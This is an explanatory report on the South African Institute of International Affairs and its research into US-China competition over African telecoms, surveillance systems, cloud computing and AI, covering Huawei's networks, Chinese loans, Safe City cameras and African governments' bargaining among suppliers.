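# The South African Institute of International Affairs on Great-Power Technology Competition in Africa

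## The institute and the technology rivalry it studies

The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is an independent foreign-policy think tank. It was founded in Cape Town in 1934, moved to Johannesburg in the decade after 1944, and is based in Jan Smuts House at the University of the Witwatersrand. Among many other subjects, its researchers and outside contributors write about the competition between the United States and China to supply Africa with digital technology: mobile networks, surveillance cameras, data centres, cloud services and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They disagree mainly about how much a country gives up when it buys these systems from a foreign company, and how it can give up less.

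SAIIA traces its origins to discussions at the Versailles Peace Conference after the First World War. In SAIIA's *Marking a Milestone* (2024), its chief executive called it one of the oldest independent policy think tanks in Africa. SAIIA says the African Union, the European Union and the United Nations are among the bodies that seek its expertise. During South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025, it helped lead the Think20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20.

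SAIIA has research programmes on governance and diplomacy, climate and natural resources, economic resilience, and foreign policy. Another, SAIIA Futures, covers questions beyond the current policy horizon. No programme is dedicated to technology, and none of the 26 projects listed in SAIIA's *Our Programmes* in August 2026 had AI, telecoms or Huawei in its title. Work on the rivalry tends to come from broader projects, such as a 2021 study of southern Africa's future that included a part on "digital geopolitics".

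Most of the institute's money comes from abroad. According to SAIIA's *Annual Review 2021-22* (2023), grants provided 33.6 million of its 38.8 million rand in revenue in the year to June 2022, and commissioned research and presentations provided another 3.4 million. The review lists thirteen funders, none of them Chinese, including the US State Department, the British, Dutch and Norwegian foreign ministries, the Swedish aid agency Sida, Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation and the Open Society Foundations.

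That donor list matters because SAIIA writes about Huawei, but there is little evidence of bias. An older donor list, SAIIA's *Core Funders*, links the State Department's grant to youth and civil-society work. Britain has a closer connection, since its foreign ministry paid for SAIIA's *China-powered ICT Infrastructure*, a briefing on Chinese-built networks in Tanzania and Cambodia. By then Britain had moved to limit its own network operators' dealings with Huawei, yet the briefing is mild. It credits the Tanzanian project with better connectivity and criticises opaque contracts most sharply. SAIIA has also held a policy dialogue on green technology with the Chinese embassy, listed among the events in SAIIA's *Global Turbulence and Regional Leadership*.

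### What it publishes, and how far to trust it

The institute describes its research as peer-reviewed, which fits some of its output better than the rest. Its most formal outlet is the *South African Journal of International Affairs*, a quarterly that dates from 1993 and is published by the academic publisher Routledge. The journal publishes outside scholars, so its articles reflect the views of the field more than those of the institute's staff. It is also selective, having received 111 article submissions in 2021 and published 28 of them as original articles.

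Besides the journal, SAIIA publishes several series of papers. Its *Policy Briefings* are short texts for decision-makers in government or business and end in recommendations. Its *Occasional Papers* analyse particular issues with less concern for policy. The most substantial SAIIA paper on Chinese technology, *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone 2020), appeared in the *Policy Insights* series. Iginio Gagliardone, who had already written a book on China and the African internet, based the paper on a database of Chinese loans and on country cases, and included footnotes that let readers check his claims.

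The opinion articles in SAIIA's *Opinion & Analysis* mostly respond to the news of the week, such as President Cyril Ramaphosa's visit to the White House in 2025. They can be well argued, but they seldom give enough detail for anyone to test the argument. For example, *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), which also ran in the newspaper Business Day, cites "a recent Stanford survey" without giving its title, so the article's figures still need checking.

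SAIIA prints the same disclaimer under its papers, its opinion pieces and its journal's web page, saying that the opinions are the author's and that the institute may not share them. This is common practice among think tanks. SAIIA therefore has no institutional position on Huawei or AI, and it does not contradict itself when one author plays down the danger of Chinese networks and another warns against dependence on any foreign supplier.

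SAIIA's work on AI in particular is small. In July 2026, its web page for items tagged "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" listed four publications, two events and one news item. The publications cover skills, digital rights and industrial policy in southern Africa, and camera surveillance in Johannesburg. None has the United States or China in its title.

The tag undercounts SAIIA's work on the subject. It omits Gagliardone's paper, a 2024 occasional paper on China's central bank digital currency, and a December 2025 *Policy Insights* study of digital public infrastructure (the shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which other services depend). The journal's August 2026 issue adds an article by Dare Leke Idowu on how African states hedge between Washington and Beijing. Even so, SAIIA has published little on the subject, and on some questions, above all ownership of computing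 power, much of the argument comes from a single opinion article.

### Networks, data centres and clouds

A call or a web page reaches an African phone through several layers of equipment. The phone exchanges radio signals with a nearby mast, or base station. Cables carry the traffic from there to switches and routers, which direct each piece of data to its next stop. Long-distance fibre-optic lines, known as the backbone, connect a country's cities, and undersea cables connect the country to the rest of the world. 5G mobile technology can connect far more devices than 4G, at far higher speeds.

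A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data, with the electricity and cooling to keep them running. A cloud service rents out such computers over the internet. A ministry or bank that uses one may never see the machines that hold its records, and it pays for their use much as it pays for electricity. AI depends on the same buildings because training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips.

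Chinese and American companies are strong in different layers of technology. The leading network companies are both Chinese: Huawei, which is private, and ZTE, which is partly state-owned. Motolani Agbebi, a researcher at Tampere University in Finland, describes how they used low prices and Chinese state credit to take market share from Ericsson, Nokia, Alcatel and Siemens. In *China's Digital Silk Road and Africa's Technological Future*, she finds Chinese firms in almost every layer of African telecoms, from undersea cables to consumer apps. In Georgetown University's *Chinese Technology in Africa*, the researcher Bulelani Jili recounts that Huawei started with switches, laid fibre backbones in Kenya and elsewhere between about 2005 and 2012, and then moved into data centres.

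In cloud services, by contrast, American companies lead. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the largest hyperscalers, control close to two-thirds of the market, according to the 2026 SAIIA article, which also puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at about 1%. AI is now a separate area of competition. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes the two powers as vying for influence over AI through different approaches to building African capacity, with development agencies also investing heavily.

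Selling routers can give a company, or the government behind it, leverage over the buyer. In 2009 Tanzania launched a national fibre backbone. The Export-Import Bank of China financed it with loans of about $264 million, and a subsidiary of the state-owned China Telecom built it. Agbebi reports that the builder made the network compatible only with Huawei routers. Anyone who wants to extend or upgrade such a network must either buy from Huawei again or pay to replace the existing equipment, which helps Huawei win later contracts.

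Finance has a similar effect. A Chinese state bank lends to an African government or its telecoms company, the borrower hires Huawei, and rivals that cannot offer a cheap loan struggle to compete. Agbebi cites an estimate of up to 57 such loans in 24 African countries, worth a total of $4.7 billion. A cloud provider has a more direct hold on its customers because they only rent the service, so it can raise the price, change the terms or cut off access. Another concern is spying, which is the basis of the US campaign against Huawei. The company rejects this concern.

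The evidence supports some of these mechanisms better than others. The Tanzanian case shows a commercial advantage for Huawei, but does not by itself show political pressure by Beijing. Gagliardone doubts that one leads to the other as easily as many assume, because Chinese companies pursue profit much as Western ones do, and their strategies sometimes conflict with their government's. Tanzania had also taken its proposal to the World Bank and other donors, but only China was willing to pay. Any fair assessment of the country's dependence must therefore consider the years it would otherwise have gone without a backbone.

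### The Digital Silk Road

China calls much of this activity the Digital Silk Road, which it announced in 2015 as the digital part of its worldwide infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative. It covers telecom networks, fibre-optic cables, data centres, satellite tracking stations, online trade and payments, and security systems. According to the SAIIA briefing, China aims partly to export its technology and partly to make foreign networks more compatible with its own, which helps Chinese companies spread their preferred technical standards.

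Most of the activity in Africa that is now called the Digital Silk Road predates the name. Huawei arrived in 1998 with a deal in Kenya, according to ADF's *5G Promises May Carry Hidden Risks for Africa* (2022). (ADF is a magazine of the US military's Africa Command and so a party to the rivalry, but the date is not in dispute.) A year later China launched its "go out" policy, which encouraged companies to expand abroad. In November 2006 ZTE signed a $1.5 billion agreement with Ethiopia's state telecoms company, the largest agreement in African telecommunications up to that time. In the 2000–2016 loan data that Gagliardone uses, official Chinese support for African communications peaked in 2006 and again in 2013, both before the name existed, at more than $2 billion each time.

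Agbebi treats the Digital Silk Road as largely a rebranding, and suggests that some companies have adopted the label to win money and political backing from Beijing. Observers also apply it to projects in countries that never joined the scheme. Any figure for "Digital Silk Road investment in Africa" therefore depends heavily on which projects its compiler includes. It is safer to ask what a given company built, on what terms, and who paid.

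### Autonomy, sovereignty and non-alignment

Three terms recur in this literature, and writers often conflate them. The first, strategic autonomy, is a state's ability to choose its partners and policies without one outside power dictating them. In July 2019, while Washington was pressing governments everywhere to drop Huawei, Ramaphosa publicly defended the company and called its technology crucial to South Africa's 5G networks (McLeod, 2019, *Huawei a 'victim' in US, China trade war*). Whether or not the choice was wise, it showed strategic autonomy because the United States wanted to prevent it and could not.

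Digital sovereignty concerns control over the data, networks, computing power and rules on which a state's digital life depends. India requires companies to store data inside the country, which secures part of that control, but it still relies on American platforms for processing power. Georgetown University's *Huawei Helping or Hindering African Countries Secure Their Data Sovereignty* warns against equating sovereignty with local storage. Data centres need capital, skills and reliable electricity, and many African governments turn to foreign companies, prominently Huawei, to build the facilities that are supposed to make them independent. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), the Brazil-based law professor Luca Belli treats sovereignty over AI as a capacity that a state has to build up. On this view, states can have more or less of it,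 and they do not gain it by passing a law.

Non-alignment is a foreign policy of dealing with rival powers without joining either side. South Africa calls its version "active non-alignment". In remarks that appear in the Munich Security Conference's *South Africa* (2025), the country's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, says the policy "is not about being neutral or abstaining from world affairs". A government can be non-aligned and still have little digital sovereignty. South Africa does not side with Washington or Beijing, but its mobile operators use Huawei equipment and its computing comes largely from American cloud providers.

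BRICS offers a possible way out of that position. The group is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since added Egypt, Ethiopia and other states. In *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, Belli (2025) traces how its members extend the idea of digital sovereignty to AI. The group appeals to African governments because states have more influence together than alone, but China, one of the two rivals, is also a member and by far the best equipped.

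Three positions on what African governments should do emerge from this material. Gagliardone's work supports accepting Chinese networks and regulating how governments use them, because he finds that weak laws and the aims of the governments buying the equipment threaten civil liberties more than the equipment's origin does.

Another position is to bargain among suppliers, treating Western infrastructure programmes as one more source of offers. SAIIA's *Africa could be the winner as the US attempts to stifle Huawei*, an opinion article from February 2020, described African governments as making a "calculated gamble" that faster development through 5G would outweigh the security risks. Idowu's journal article on hedging takes up the same theme six years later.

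The remaining position is joint ownership of computing power. The 2026 SAIIA article, written after South Africa had to withdraw a draft AI policy that contained invented references, defines sovereignty as "the capacity to choose your dependencies rather than have them imposed". It argues that only those who own the machines will get to write the rules. It proposes that the New Development Bank, set up by the BRICS states, help pay for them.

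## Chinese networks in Africa: development, influence and surveillance

### Huawei and the 5G gamble

Huawei had already built much of Africa's mobile network when the United States began urging governments to drop the company. IEEE ComSoc's *China (led by Huawei) in bid to take over Africa's telecom networks* (2021) cites an Atlantic Council estimate that Huawei built about half of the continent's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks. Donadieu's *Huawei turns to Africa to offset US blacklist* (2019) reports that the company sought to strengthen its position in Africa while American officials warned that its equipment could be a Trojan horse for Chinese intelligence.

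The best-known African allegation concerns the African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa, where Huawei had installed the computer system. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that for five years the system had sent data to servers in Shanghai between midnight and two in the morning. The African Union and Chinese officials denied it, according to MyJoyOnline's *Why Huawei’s Google woes worry Africa*. Nanyang Technological University's *United States and China trade barbs over Huawei in Africa again* mentions that Vodafone in Italy reportedly found weaknesses in 2011 that could have given Huawei unauthorised access to its network. The African Union allegation is more serious because it describes an actual transfer of data, while the Italian case is evidence only that access was possible. However, the African Union itself rejects the allegation.

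SAIIA's February 2020 article on Huawei treats spying as only part of the dispute and the power to set engineering standards for the coming decades' technology as the larger prize. The Trump administration had even suggested buying controlling stakes in Ericsson and Nokia. The article also shows the risks a compromise could carry. Britain had just limited Huawei to 35% of a network's equipment and kept it out of the core, which annoyed both Washington and the British operators that would have to replace equipment. When Germany considered restrictions, China hinted that German carmakers might suffer in the Chinese market. The German example is the article's best evidence of political risk, but it shows Beijing using trade to protect Huawei's sales, not using Huawei's networks to put pressure on a customer.

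The article predicted that Africa could become an early adopter of 5G if the dispute over Huawei delayed the technology in rich countries while African governments kept using the company's equipment. There were already some signs of this: several African countries had run closed tests, the South African company Rain had launched 5G data services in 2019, and Vodacom planned to follow in 2020, both with Huawei equipment.

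The forecast was wrong for the continent as a whole. 5G signals reached 12% of Africans by 2025, compared with 74% of people in Europe and 70% in Asia-Pacific, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecoms agency, in The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. Ericsson's *Network coverage* gives about 10% at the end of 2025, the lowest of any region. Use is lower still, with 5G making up no more than 2% of mobile broadband subscriptions in Africa and more than 40% in Europe, the Americas and Asia-Pacific, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025). *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, forecasts that 5G will account for 21% of African connections by 2030, compared with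 57% worldwide. Even in South Africa, where Rain started early, the forecast is only 42%.

The article assumed that access to Huawei's equipment would decide who got 5G first, but the harder problem in Africa is that people cannot afford to use the networks they already have. GSMA calculates that 63% of the population has mobile broadband coverage but is not online, while only 9% has no coverage. It identifies the main obstacles as the price of devices, a lack of digital skills and social barriers. Keeping Huawei removed none of these, and the 5G gains that were supposed to justify the risk have mostly not arrived. This does not make keeping Huawei a mistake, because Africans mostly use its equipment for 3G and 4G, and replacing it would have cost money without bringing more people online.

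American pressure continued nonetheless, and Washington and Beijing had another public exchange over Huawei's African business in May 2022. In *Huawei or the US way*, van der Westhuizen (2024) asks why South Africa and Brazil never came to treat Huawei's 5G as a security threat. His framework focuses on how well the people who issue a warning match the audience they need to persuade. The framework is useful here because American warnings about surveillance had to persuade governments that already knew Huawei as a supplier.

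### What the loans bought

In a December 2020 paper, Gagliardone disputes the assumption that China exports its own model of the internet to the countries where it builds networks. That assumption underlies predictions like that of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested in 2018 that the internet might split in two within 10 or 15 years, with China at the centre of one half. Gagliardone finds that Chinese-backed projects in Africa vary a good deal, because Beijing mostly financed what African governments asked for. Chinese officials have also avoided presenting their internet as an example to follow. The Chinese system of control would be hard to turn into instructions for anyone else, because it grew by trial and error over two decades, along with its own bureaucracy and norms.

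His loan figures come from the China-Africa Research Initiative at Johns Hopkins University, which verified $6,766 million in Chinese loans for communications in Africa between 2000 and 2016. Only 27 countries received any. Ethiopia received $3,162 million, or 47%, and the other 26 received an average of about $139 million each over the 17 years. The amounts varied, but sums of that order pay for a particular project, such as a backbone or a government network, and are too small to rebuild a country's whole communications system. Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo all borrowed heavily from China for roads or power, but took far less for telecoms than Ethiopia did.

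Gagliardone still sees harm in the loans. Because they served diplomacy, they went to governments, strengthening them against the private companies and civil society organisations that an open information society also needs. He worries most about authoritarian states, but thinks the loans can shift power towards the government in democracies too. This is a more modest charge than exporting authoritarianism, and harder to test, because we would need to know how strong those companies and organisations would have become with a different kind of finance.

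Ethiopia, where Chinese influence should be clearest, also relied on American and European help with surveillance. After the 2006 agreement with ZTE, China provided another $1.6 billion in 2012 for ZTE and Huawei to continue the network's expansion. But the United States was the first foreign power to train Ethiopian intelligence officers in tapping online communications. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a National Security Agency operation called Lion's Pride, which began in 2002 as a modest effort to eavesdrop on Somalia, Sudan and Yemen and later grew. The Ethiopian government also bought FinSpy, a program for remotely accessing infected computers, from a firm based first in Britain and then in Germany. Hacking Team, an Italian company, helped it obtain the communications of opposition leaders and journalists living abroad. Gagliardone imagines an Ethiopian spy with American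 training who used European software to collect data from a Chinese-built network. He argues that the Ethiopian government chose each supplier for its own purposes, so an account of China's role alone would leave out the American and European contributions.

Gagliardone uses Ethiopia as his strongest evidence that Chinese loans had not damaged civil liberties. Under Abiy Ahmed, who had earlier run the country's network security agency, the government let critical journalists return from exile and began to open the telecoms market. Gagliardone expected bids from African and European operators but none from China.

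In November 2020, a month before the paper came out, war broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and the ruling party of the northern region of Tigray, and Tigray went without phone and internet service for much of the next two years. The telecoms market did open, and a consortium led by Kenya's Safaricom won a licence in 2021, but the war ended the broader optimism about free expression, so Ethiopia can no longer be used as proof that the loans did no harm. It still fits Gagliardone's underlying argument fairly well, because the same Chinese-built network was in place during both the opening and the blackout, while the politics changed.

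Influence might also appear in votes at international bodies, which a study of civil liberties would miss. Tugendhat and Voo (2021), in *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance*, looked for it at the ITU, where each country has one vote. The Johns Hopkins initiative issued the study, and SAIIA republished its abstract. Between September 2019 and May 2020, Chinese companies, academics and officials asked two ITU working groups to begin work on "New IP", a replacement for TCP/IP, the basic rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. They argued that TCP/IP would be too slow for uses of 5G such as remote surgery.

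The proposal mattered politically for two reasons. First, a Huawei paper on New IP referred to "Many Networks", which critics took to mean an internet that governments could divide along national borders. Second, moving protocol work from the Internet Engineering Task Force to the ITU would let governments decide, including African governments with no large technology companies of their own. The task force, a non-profit based in the United States, has looked after TCP/IP since 1986. Anyone may take part, but North American and European companies dominate because they can pay experts to attend.

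In July 2020 two groups of African countries declared their support for a Chinese proposal. It was the only time in 11 years of working-group records that an alliance of African states had done so, and some of the countries, such as Tanzania and South Sudan, had never taken part in the working groups before. Tugendhat and Voo compared the signatories with the countries that had received Chinese technology loans between 2000 and 2018, and found very little relationship. Most borrowers did not sign, including Ethiopia, which had by then received just over $3.5 billion. In their loan data, as in Gagliardone's, Chinese lending peaked before the Digital Silk Road.

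Tugendhat and Voo think many African governments probably liked the proposal for domestic reasons, though they accept that Chinese diplomacy may have persuaded some by other means. Their result is evidence against a simple trade of loans for support. But it rests on one declaration, made before the ITU's members were due to decide on the proposal in March 2022, and comparing two lists of countries cannot show what Beijing asked of anyone in private. Countries that had never attended before did suddenly appear, which suggests that somebody organised them.

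*New Dimensions of Growth and Development in Africa–China Cooperation* (Prinsloo, 2021) is SAIIA's most favourable account of digital cooperation with China. The briefing is based on two days of dialogues that SAIIA and the Chinese embassy hosted in October 2020. A joint China–Africa research programme and the Swedish aid agency supported its publication. Its digital section is about development. Prinsloo sees automation as a threat to African plans for factory jobs and suggests that most countries will need to embrace it in some industries and limit it in others. He wants data protection that still lets data flow across borders, and common rules under the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement to create a single African market.

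His most interesting argument is that African states, if they negotiated together, could influence how foreign companies behave in their markets, as Beijing did by using the size of its own. He does not apply this lesson to Chinese suppliers, and he mentions neither Huawei nor surveillance in the digital section. Readers will therefore learn little about the risks, but his advice would strengthen African governments in dealing with suppliers from any country.

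### Safe Cities and the case for a ban

Gagliardone is much more concerned about surveillance cameras than about loans. Huawei's Safe City package links cameras and sensors across a city to an operations centre, where software analyses the data as it comes in. ZTE sells a similar package called Smart City. The services range from reading utility meters to predictive policing, which uses past data to guess where crime will occur. The companies are more willing than Chinese officials to present China as a model, and ZTE's sales presentations advertise results from the Chinese city of Yinchuan. Gagliardone counts 16 African countries with such Huawei contracts in 2019, although he lists only 15. ZTE had projects in five.

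Both democracies and authoritarian governments buy these systems. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, identified 73 Safe City agreements in 52 countries. It found that 71% of the agreements were in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "partly free" or "not free". But 71% were also in middle-income countries, and CSIS considers income about as good a predictor as freedom. Gagliardone, citing a global survey by the researcher Steven Feldstein, finds no apparent link between the type of regime and the decision to buy. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, reaches the same view from later research. A count of buyers alone cannot show whether unfree countries are more likely to buy, because it leaves out the unfree countries that bought nothing.

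Gagliardone thinks the type of regime does affect the likelihood of abuse. Human rights standards require surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, yet governments seldom hold a public debate before they install a Safe City, and Chinese companies will sell to them regardless. He favours regulation that includes standards binding suppliers from every country.

In *The City Surveillance State*, a SAIIA briefing about Johannesburg, Kwet (2021) argues that regulation of that kind is too weak. The city's surveillance centre had 512 cameras and was testing facial recognition. Hikvision of China supplied the basic cameras and Huawei the facial recognition, but Genetec of Canada supplied some of the video management software, Geutebrück of Germany some of the number-plate readers, and IBM recording equipment. Kwet traces the idea of the safe city to New York, where police began using computer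 statistics in the 1990s to decide where to send officers. He does not think replacing the Chinese parts would solve anything.

His main argument concerns how camera networks could be used after they are installed. Old cameras recorded blurred pictures of one place, whereas a modern network can follow a person across a city and flag behaviour that software classifies as unusual. City officials told him they envisaged using facial recognition to police undocumented people and video analysis to police protests over public services. Once the network exists, a new city government or a crisis could remove any legal limits that had made it acceptable. He therefore wants South Africa to abolish the surveillance centres, ban the automated analysis of video in public places with rare exceptions (such as detecting a body on a railway track), and forbid cities from connecting private camera networks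 to their own. Residents' committees would decide on any limited surveillance that remained.

Gagliardone and Kwet propose different remedies, but both think the buyer's politics and the surrounding society matter more than where the equipment comes from. Gagliardone draws on Kwet's earlier reporting on private cameras in wealthy South African neighbourhoods, where software from Australia and Israel disproportionately flagged black people as potential threats. The two disagree about whether a government that has bought a surveillance system can be trusted to obey limits on its use.

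Reports from Uganda and Zambia make that trust harder to defend and make the supplier look less passive. According to a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation that Gagliardone cites, Huawei technicians helped both governments track political opponents. In 2017 the company had invited Ugandan security officials to study its video surveillance system in Algiers, and one official admitted that they had "discussed hacking individuals in the opposition". Uganda signed a $126 million camera contract with Huawei in 2019. Roberts (2023) writes in *Safety and regulating risks* that the authorities later used Huawei's facial recognition to identify hundreds of supporters of the opposition politician Bobi Wine for arrest. Huawei maintains that its systems are for public safety. If the newspaper's account is right, company staff took part in the abuse, and rules that bind only the buyer would not cover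 them. As Gagliardone relays it, however, the account describes help for African security services and does not establish that Beijing directed that help.

Governments justify the cameras as a way to reduce crime, and the best African evidence on this comes from Kenya. Huawei equipped Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014, and its Nairobi system had 1,800 high-definition cameras and a command centre supporting more than 9,000 police officers, according to a publication of Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Huawei claimed that crime in the areas covered fell by 46% in 2015. Kenyan police figures, which CSIS checked, show a smaller fall in Nairobi that year and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed.

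Thomas Lynch, an industry analyst who visited Nairobi before and after the installation, gave a more favourable account. He told the Africa-China Reporting Project that the improvement in public safety was undeniable. Before the installation, police had lacked coordination and could take hours to answer a call. Faster responses are a benefit, and they might even raise the crime figures by encouraging people to report more. But police can respond faster without facial recognition, and the figures do not support Huawei's 46%. Officials in Johannesburg likewise admitted to Kwet that they had no studies showing that their cameras reduced crime.

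Jili, who studies Nairobi, observes that officials tend to treat a surveillance system's failure as a reason to buy more of it. He also suggests that leaders buy surveillance to strengthen the state but hand parts of policing to a foreign company. They would therefore gain more control over citizens in exchange for less digital sovereignty, though he offers this argument as a hypothesis for research still under way.

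In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and the African Digital Rights Network published a survey of 11 African countries. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that these countries had spent at least $2 billion on such systems. Nigeria accounted for more than $470 million of that, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The total for the continent must be higher, because Roberts, who co-wrote the survey, had earlier found that Ghana and Morocco each spent more than $250 million, and neither is among the 11 countries listed in Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Together the two surveys imply spending of more than $2.5 billion in 13 countries.

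Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* that Chinese companies supplied all 11. This is weak evidence of their market share, because the survey set out to map Chinese surveillance. Not all the money is Chinese. Ghana paid for a second phase of 8,400 cameras with $200 million from the Export-Import Bank of China and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana. The survey also found that governments frequently used the systems against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, which is more troubling than its totals. Wairagala Wakabi, its co-editor, makes the same charge in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026).

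The researchers blame weak law and oversight, much as Gagliardone did in 2020. But the results in countries that have tried regulation are not encouraging. Kenya installed its cameras five years before it passed a privacy law, and Freedom House still rated its internet only "partly free" after the law took effect in 2019, according to the news site Domino Theory. Morocco's data protection commission declared a moratorium on facial recognition, which lapsed, and in August 2022 the authorities invited bids for a system at Rabat's airport. South Africa also has a data protection act, but a leading regulator told Kwet that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public places.

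All of this supports Kwet's suspicion that legal limits fail once a government wants the cameras. The ban he proposes has the same weakness, because it is also a law and would have to be passed by the governments that are ordering the cameras.

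## Bargaining among China, the United States and other suppliers

An African government that will not ban Chinese equipment but does not want to depend on it can try to make suppliers compete for its business. In a 2023 article in SAIIA's journal, Mzukisi Qobo and Mjumo Mzyece worry that the rivalry between the United States and China will turn African countries into pawns, as the Cold War did, and examine what those countries can do about it.

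Their analysis uses the idea of structural power, a term Susan Strange made familiar in the 1980s. It means the ability to shape the conditions in which others make choices, without having to give them orders. *Africa's agency in the competing narratives of external partners* (Kinnes and Rubidge, 2023) gives an example that fits this idea. Since 2019, American restrictions have kept Gmail, Google Maps and YouTube off new Huawei phones. Neither the Africans who buy these phones nor their governments had a say in the dispute.

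Qobo and Mzyece look for such power in technology, global supply chains and trade. Considering these together helps because a country that is weak in one may have something to offer in another. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for instance, makes no network equipment but mines much of the cobalt used in batteries.

Qobo and Mzyece find Africa institutionally unprepared for the rivalry. The pandemic had left many states in their worst social and economic crisis since independence, with debt problems on a scale last seen in the 1980s. They also blame poor governance, weak economic performance, a difficult trading environment and Africa's marginal place in the world economy. Governments can do much more about the first two than about the others.

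They mainly recommend that African countries strengthen their agency, meaning their capacity to shape their dealings with outside powers. This is sensible but hard to act on, because they find that African countries lack this capacity. Their evidence also ends in late 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and before most of the Western infrastructure money was on offer. In an earlier book chapter quoted by Kinnes and Rubidge, Qobo gave the more practical advice that African states should protect their right to choose from the widest possible range of partners and technologies. A supplier has a reason to offer better terms if it knows the buyer can go elsewhere.

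### Chinese and Japanese offers

Shaun Kinnes and Laura Rubidge, both of SAIIA, wrote their comparison of China and Japan as a working paper for the University of the Witwatersrand. They collected 32 documents, mostly policy papers, speeches and articles by officials, with 17 on China's digital cooperation with Africa and 15 on Japan's. They gave a document 1 point if it described the relationship as "transactional", an exchange that benefits both sides but changes neither. A document got 10 points if it described the relationship as "transformational", a long-term partnership in which both sides grow, and 5 if it described it as both.

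The Chinese documents were mostly transactional, while the Japanese ones were almost always transformational. In a plan for digital innovation, China promises to "share its digital technologies with Africa", which leaves little room for African ownership. Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, said in 2014 that Japan was investing to grow together with African countries. Japan's development agency has also supported Rwanda's national technology plan, including a laboratory called kLab where young Rwandans work on their own ideas.

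But the scores measure wording, and Kinnes and Rubidge acknowledge that they gave little attention to results. One of their Japanese examples looks rather transactional. Japan's state-owned bank for international cooperation lent $65.8 million for an undersea cable between Angola and the Americas, which the Japanese company NEC helped to build. The bank said the loan would help revitalise Angola's economy and also keep Japanese industry competitive. China financed Tanzania's backbone in much the same way. Some Chinese projects also include the kind of support that Japan advertises. When the PEACE undersea cable reached Seychelles in 2022, local technicians received certificates for training in running and repairing the new facility.

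In August 2022 Japan pledged Africa $30 billion in aid and investment over three years, but its digital projects there remain much smaller than China's. Kinnes and Rubidge therefore advise pragmatism, since Africa is in no position to turn down much assistance from either country. They give the example of the African Union, which signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2019, a year after the allegations of spying at its headquarters.

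The institute's work still finds some room for African governments to bargain. Japan used to hold its summit with African leaders, the Tokyo International Conference on African Development, every five years and always in Japan. In 2016 it held the summit in Nairobi and moved to a three-year cycle. The scholar Takeshi Daimon-Sato, whom the institute's work cites, attributes the change partly to China's rival forum, which already met every three years and alternated between Beijing and an African city. Competition changed Japan's behaviour here, but the gain was diplomatic. It does not show that any African government got a cheaper network or a better contract.

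Kinnes and Rubidge also think accusations of setting "debt traps" made Chinese lenders more flexible about repayment. That would be a more valuable concession, although much of the pressure came from China's critics abroad rather than African negotiators.

### Western money and American AI

The European Union launched its infrastructure programme, Global Gateway, in December 2021 and promised up to €300 billion worldwide by 2027, about half of it for Africa. The G7 countries followed in June 2022 with the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment, through which they aimed to raise $600 billion by 2027. Both totals include private investment that the governments hoped to attract, and both cover energy, transport and health as well as digital networks, so they are a poor guide to how much a telecoms minister can borrow.

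*Geoeconomics & Resource Competition*, from Georgetown University, concludes that delays make American financing impractical for governments with fixed schedules, however much money is available. The delays also weaken a government's bargaining position with China, because a Chinese bank has little reason to improve its offer if the American money will arrive after the project is due to start.

The United States now also promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his administration to create a programme to sell complete packages of American technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications. A complete package could save a government with few engineers a lot of work, but it has the same drawback as Tanzania's Huawei-only routers, because a buyer who takes every layer from one country will find it harder to replace any of them later.

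Laura Mahrenbach and Maximilian Mayer, political scientists based in Germany, are sceptical of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. In Körber-Stiftung's *Tested, Trusted, Torn?* (2026), they call it "allegedly win-win". They see it as one of the ways Washington exploits its technological lead, and compare it with China's controls on rare earth exports.

### Kenya's two 5G suppliers

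Kenya is the best-known African case of a country using several suppliers. Safaricom, its partly state-owned main mobile operator, first planned its 5G network with Huawei but had added Nokia of Finland by the time it launched the service in March 2021, according to WeeTracker's *No Harm, No Foul?* (2021). The government did not present this as a retreat from Huawei. Nyabiage's *Kenya to continue working with Huawei on 5G roll-out, IT minister says* quotes the IT minister, Joe Mucheru, as saying that officials had vetted the Huawei-built networks, which "met set standards".

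In *How Should African Countries Respond to the Re-Emergence of Techno-Geopolitics?*, Mandira Bagwandeen interprets the choice as a deliberate response to American pressure and an example of African agency. She recommends that other African countries become "digitally non-aligned" by using several suppliers wherever they can.

Using equipment from both Huawei and Nokia protects Safaricom in some ways. If American sanctions stopped Huawei from obtaining parts, or if Huawei raised its prices, Safaricom could give more of the network to Nokia. Huawei and Nokia also each know that the other is ready to take its place, which should help Safaricom negotiate extensions and upgrades.

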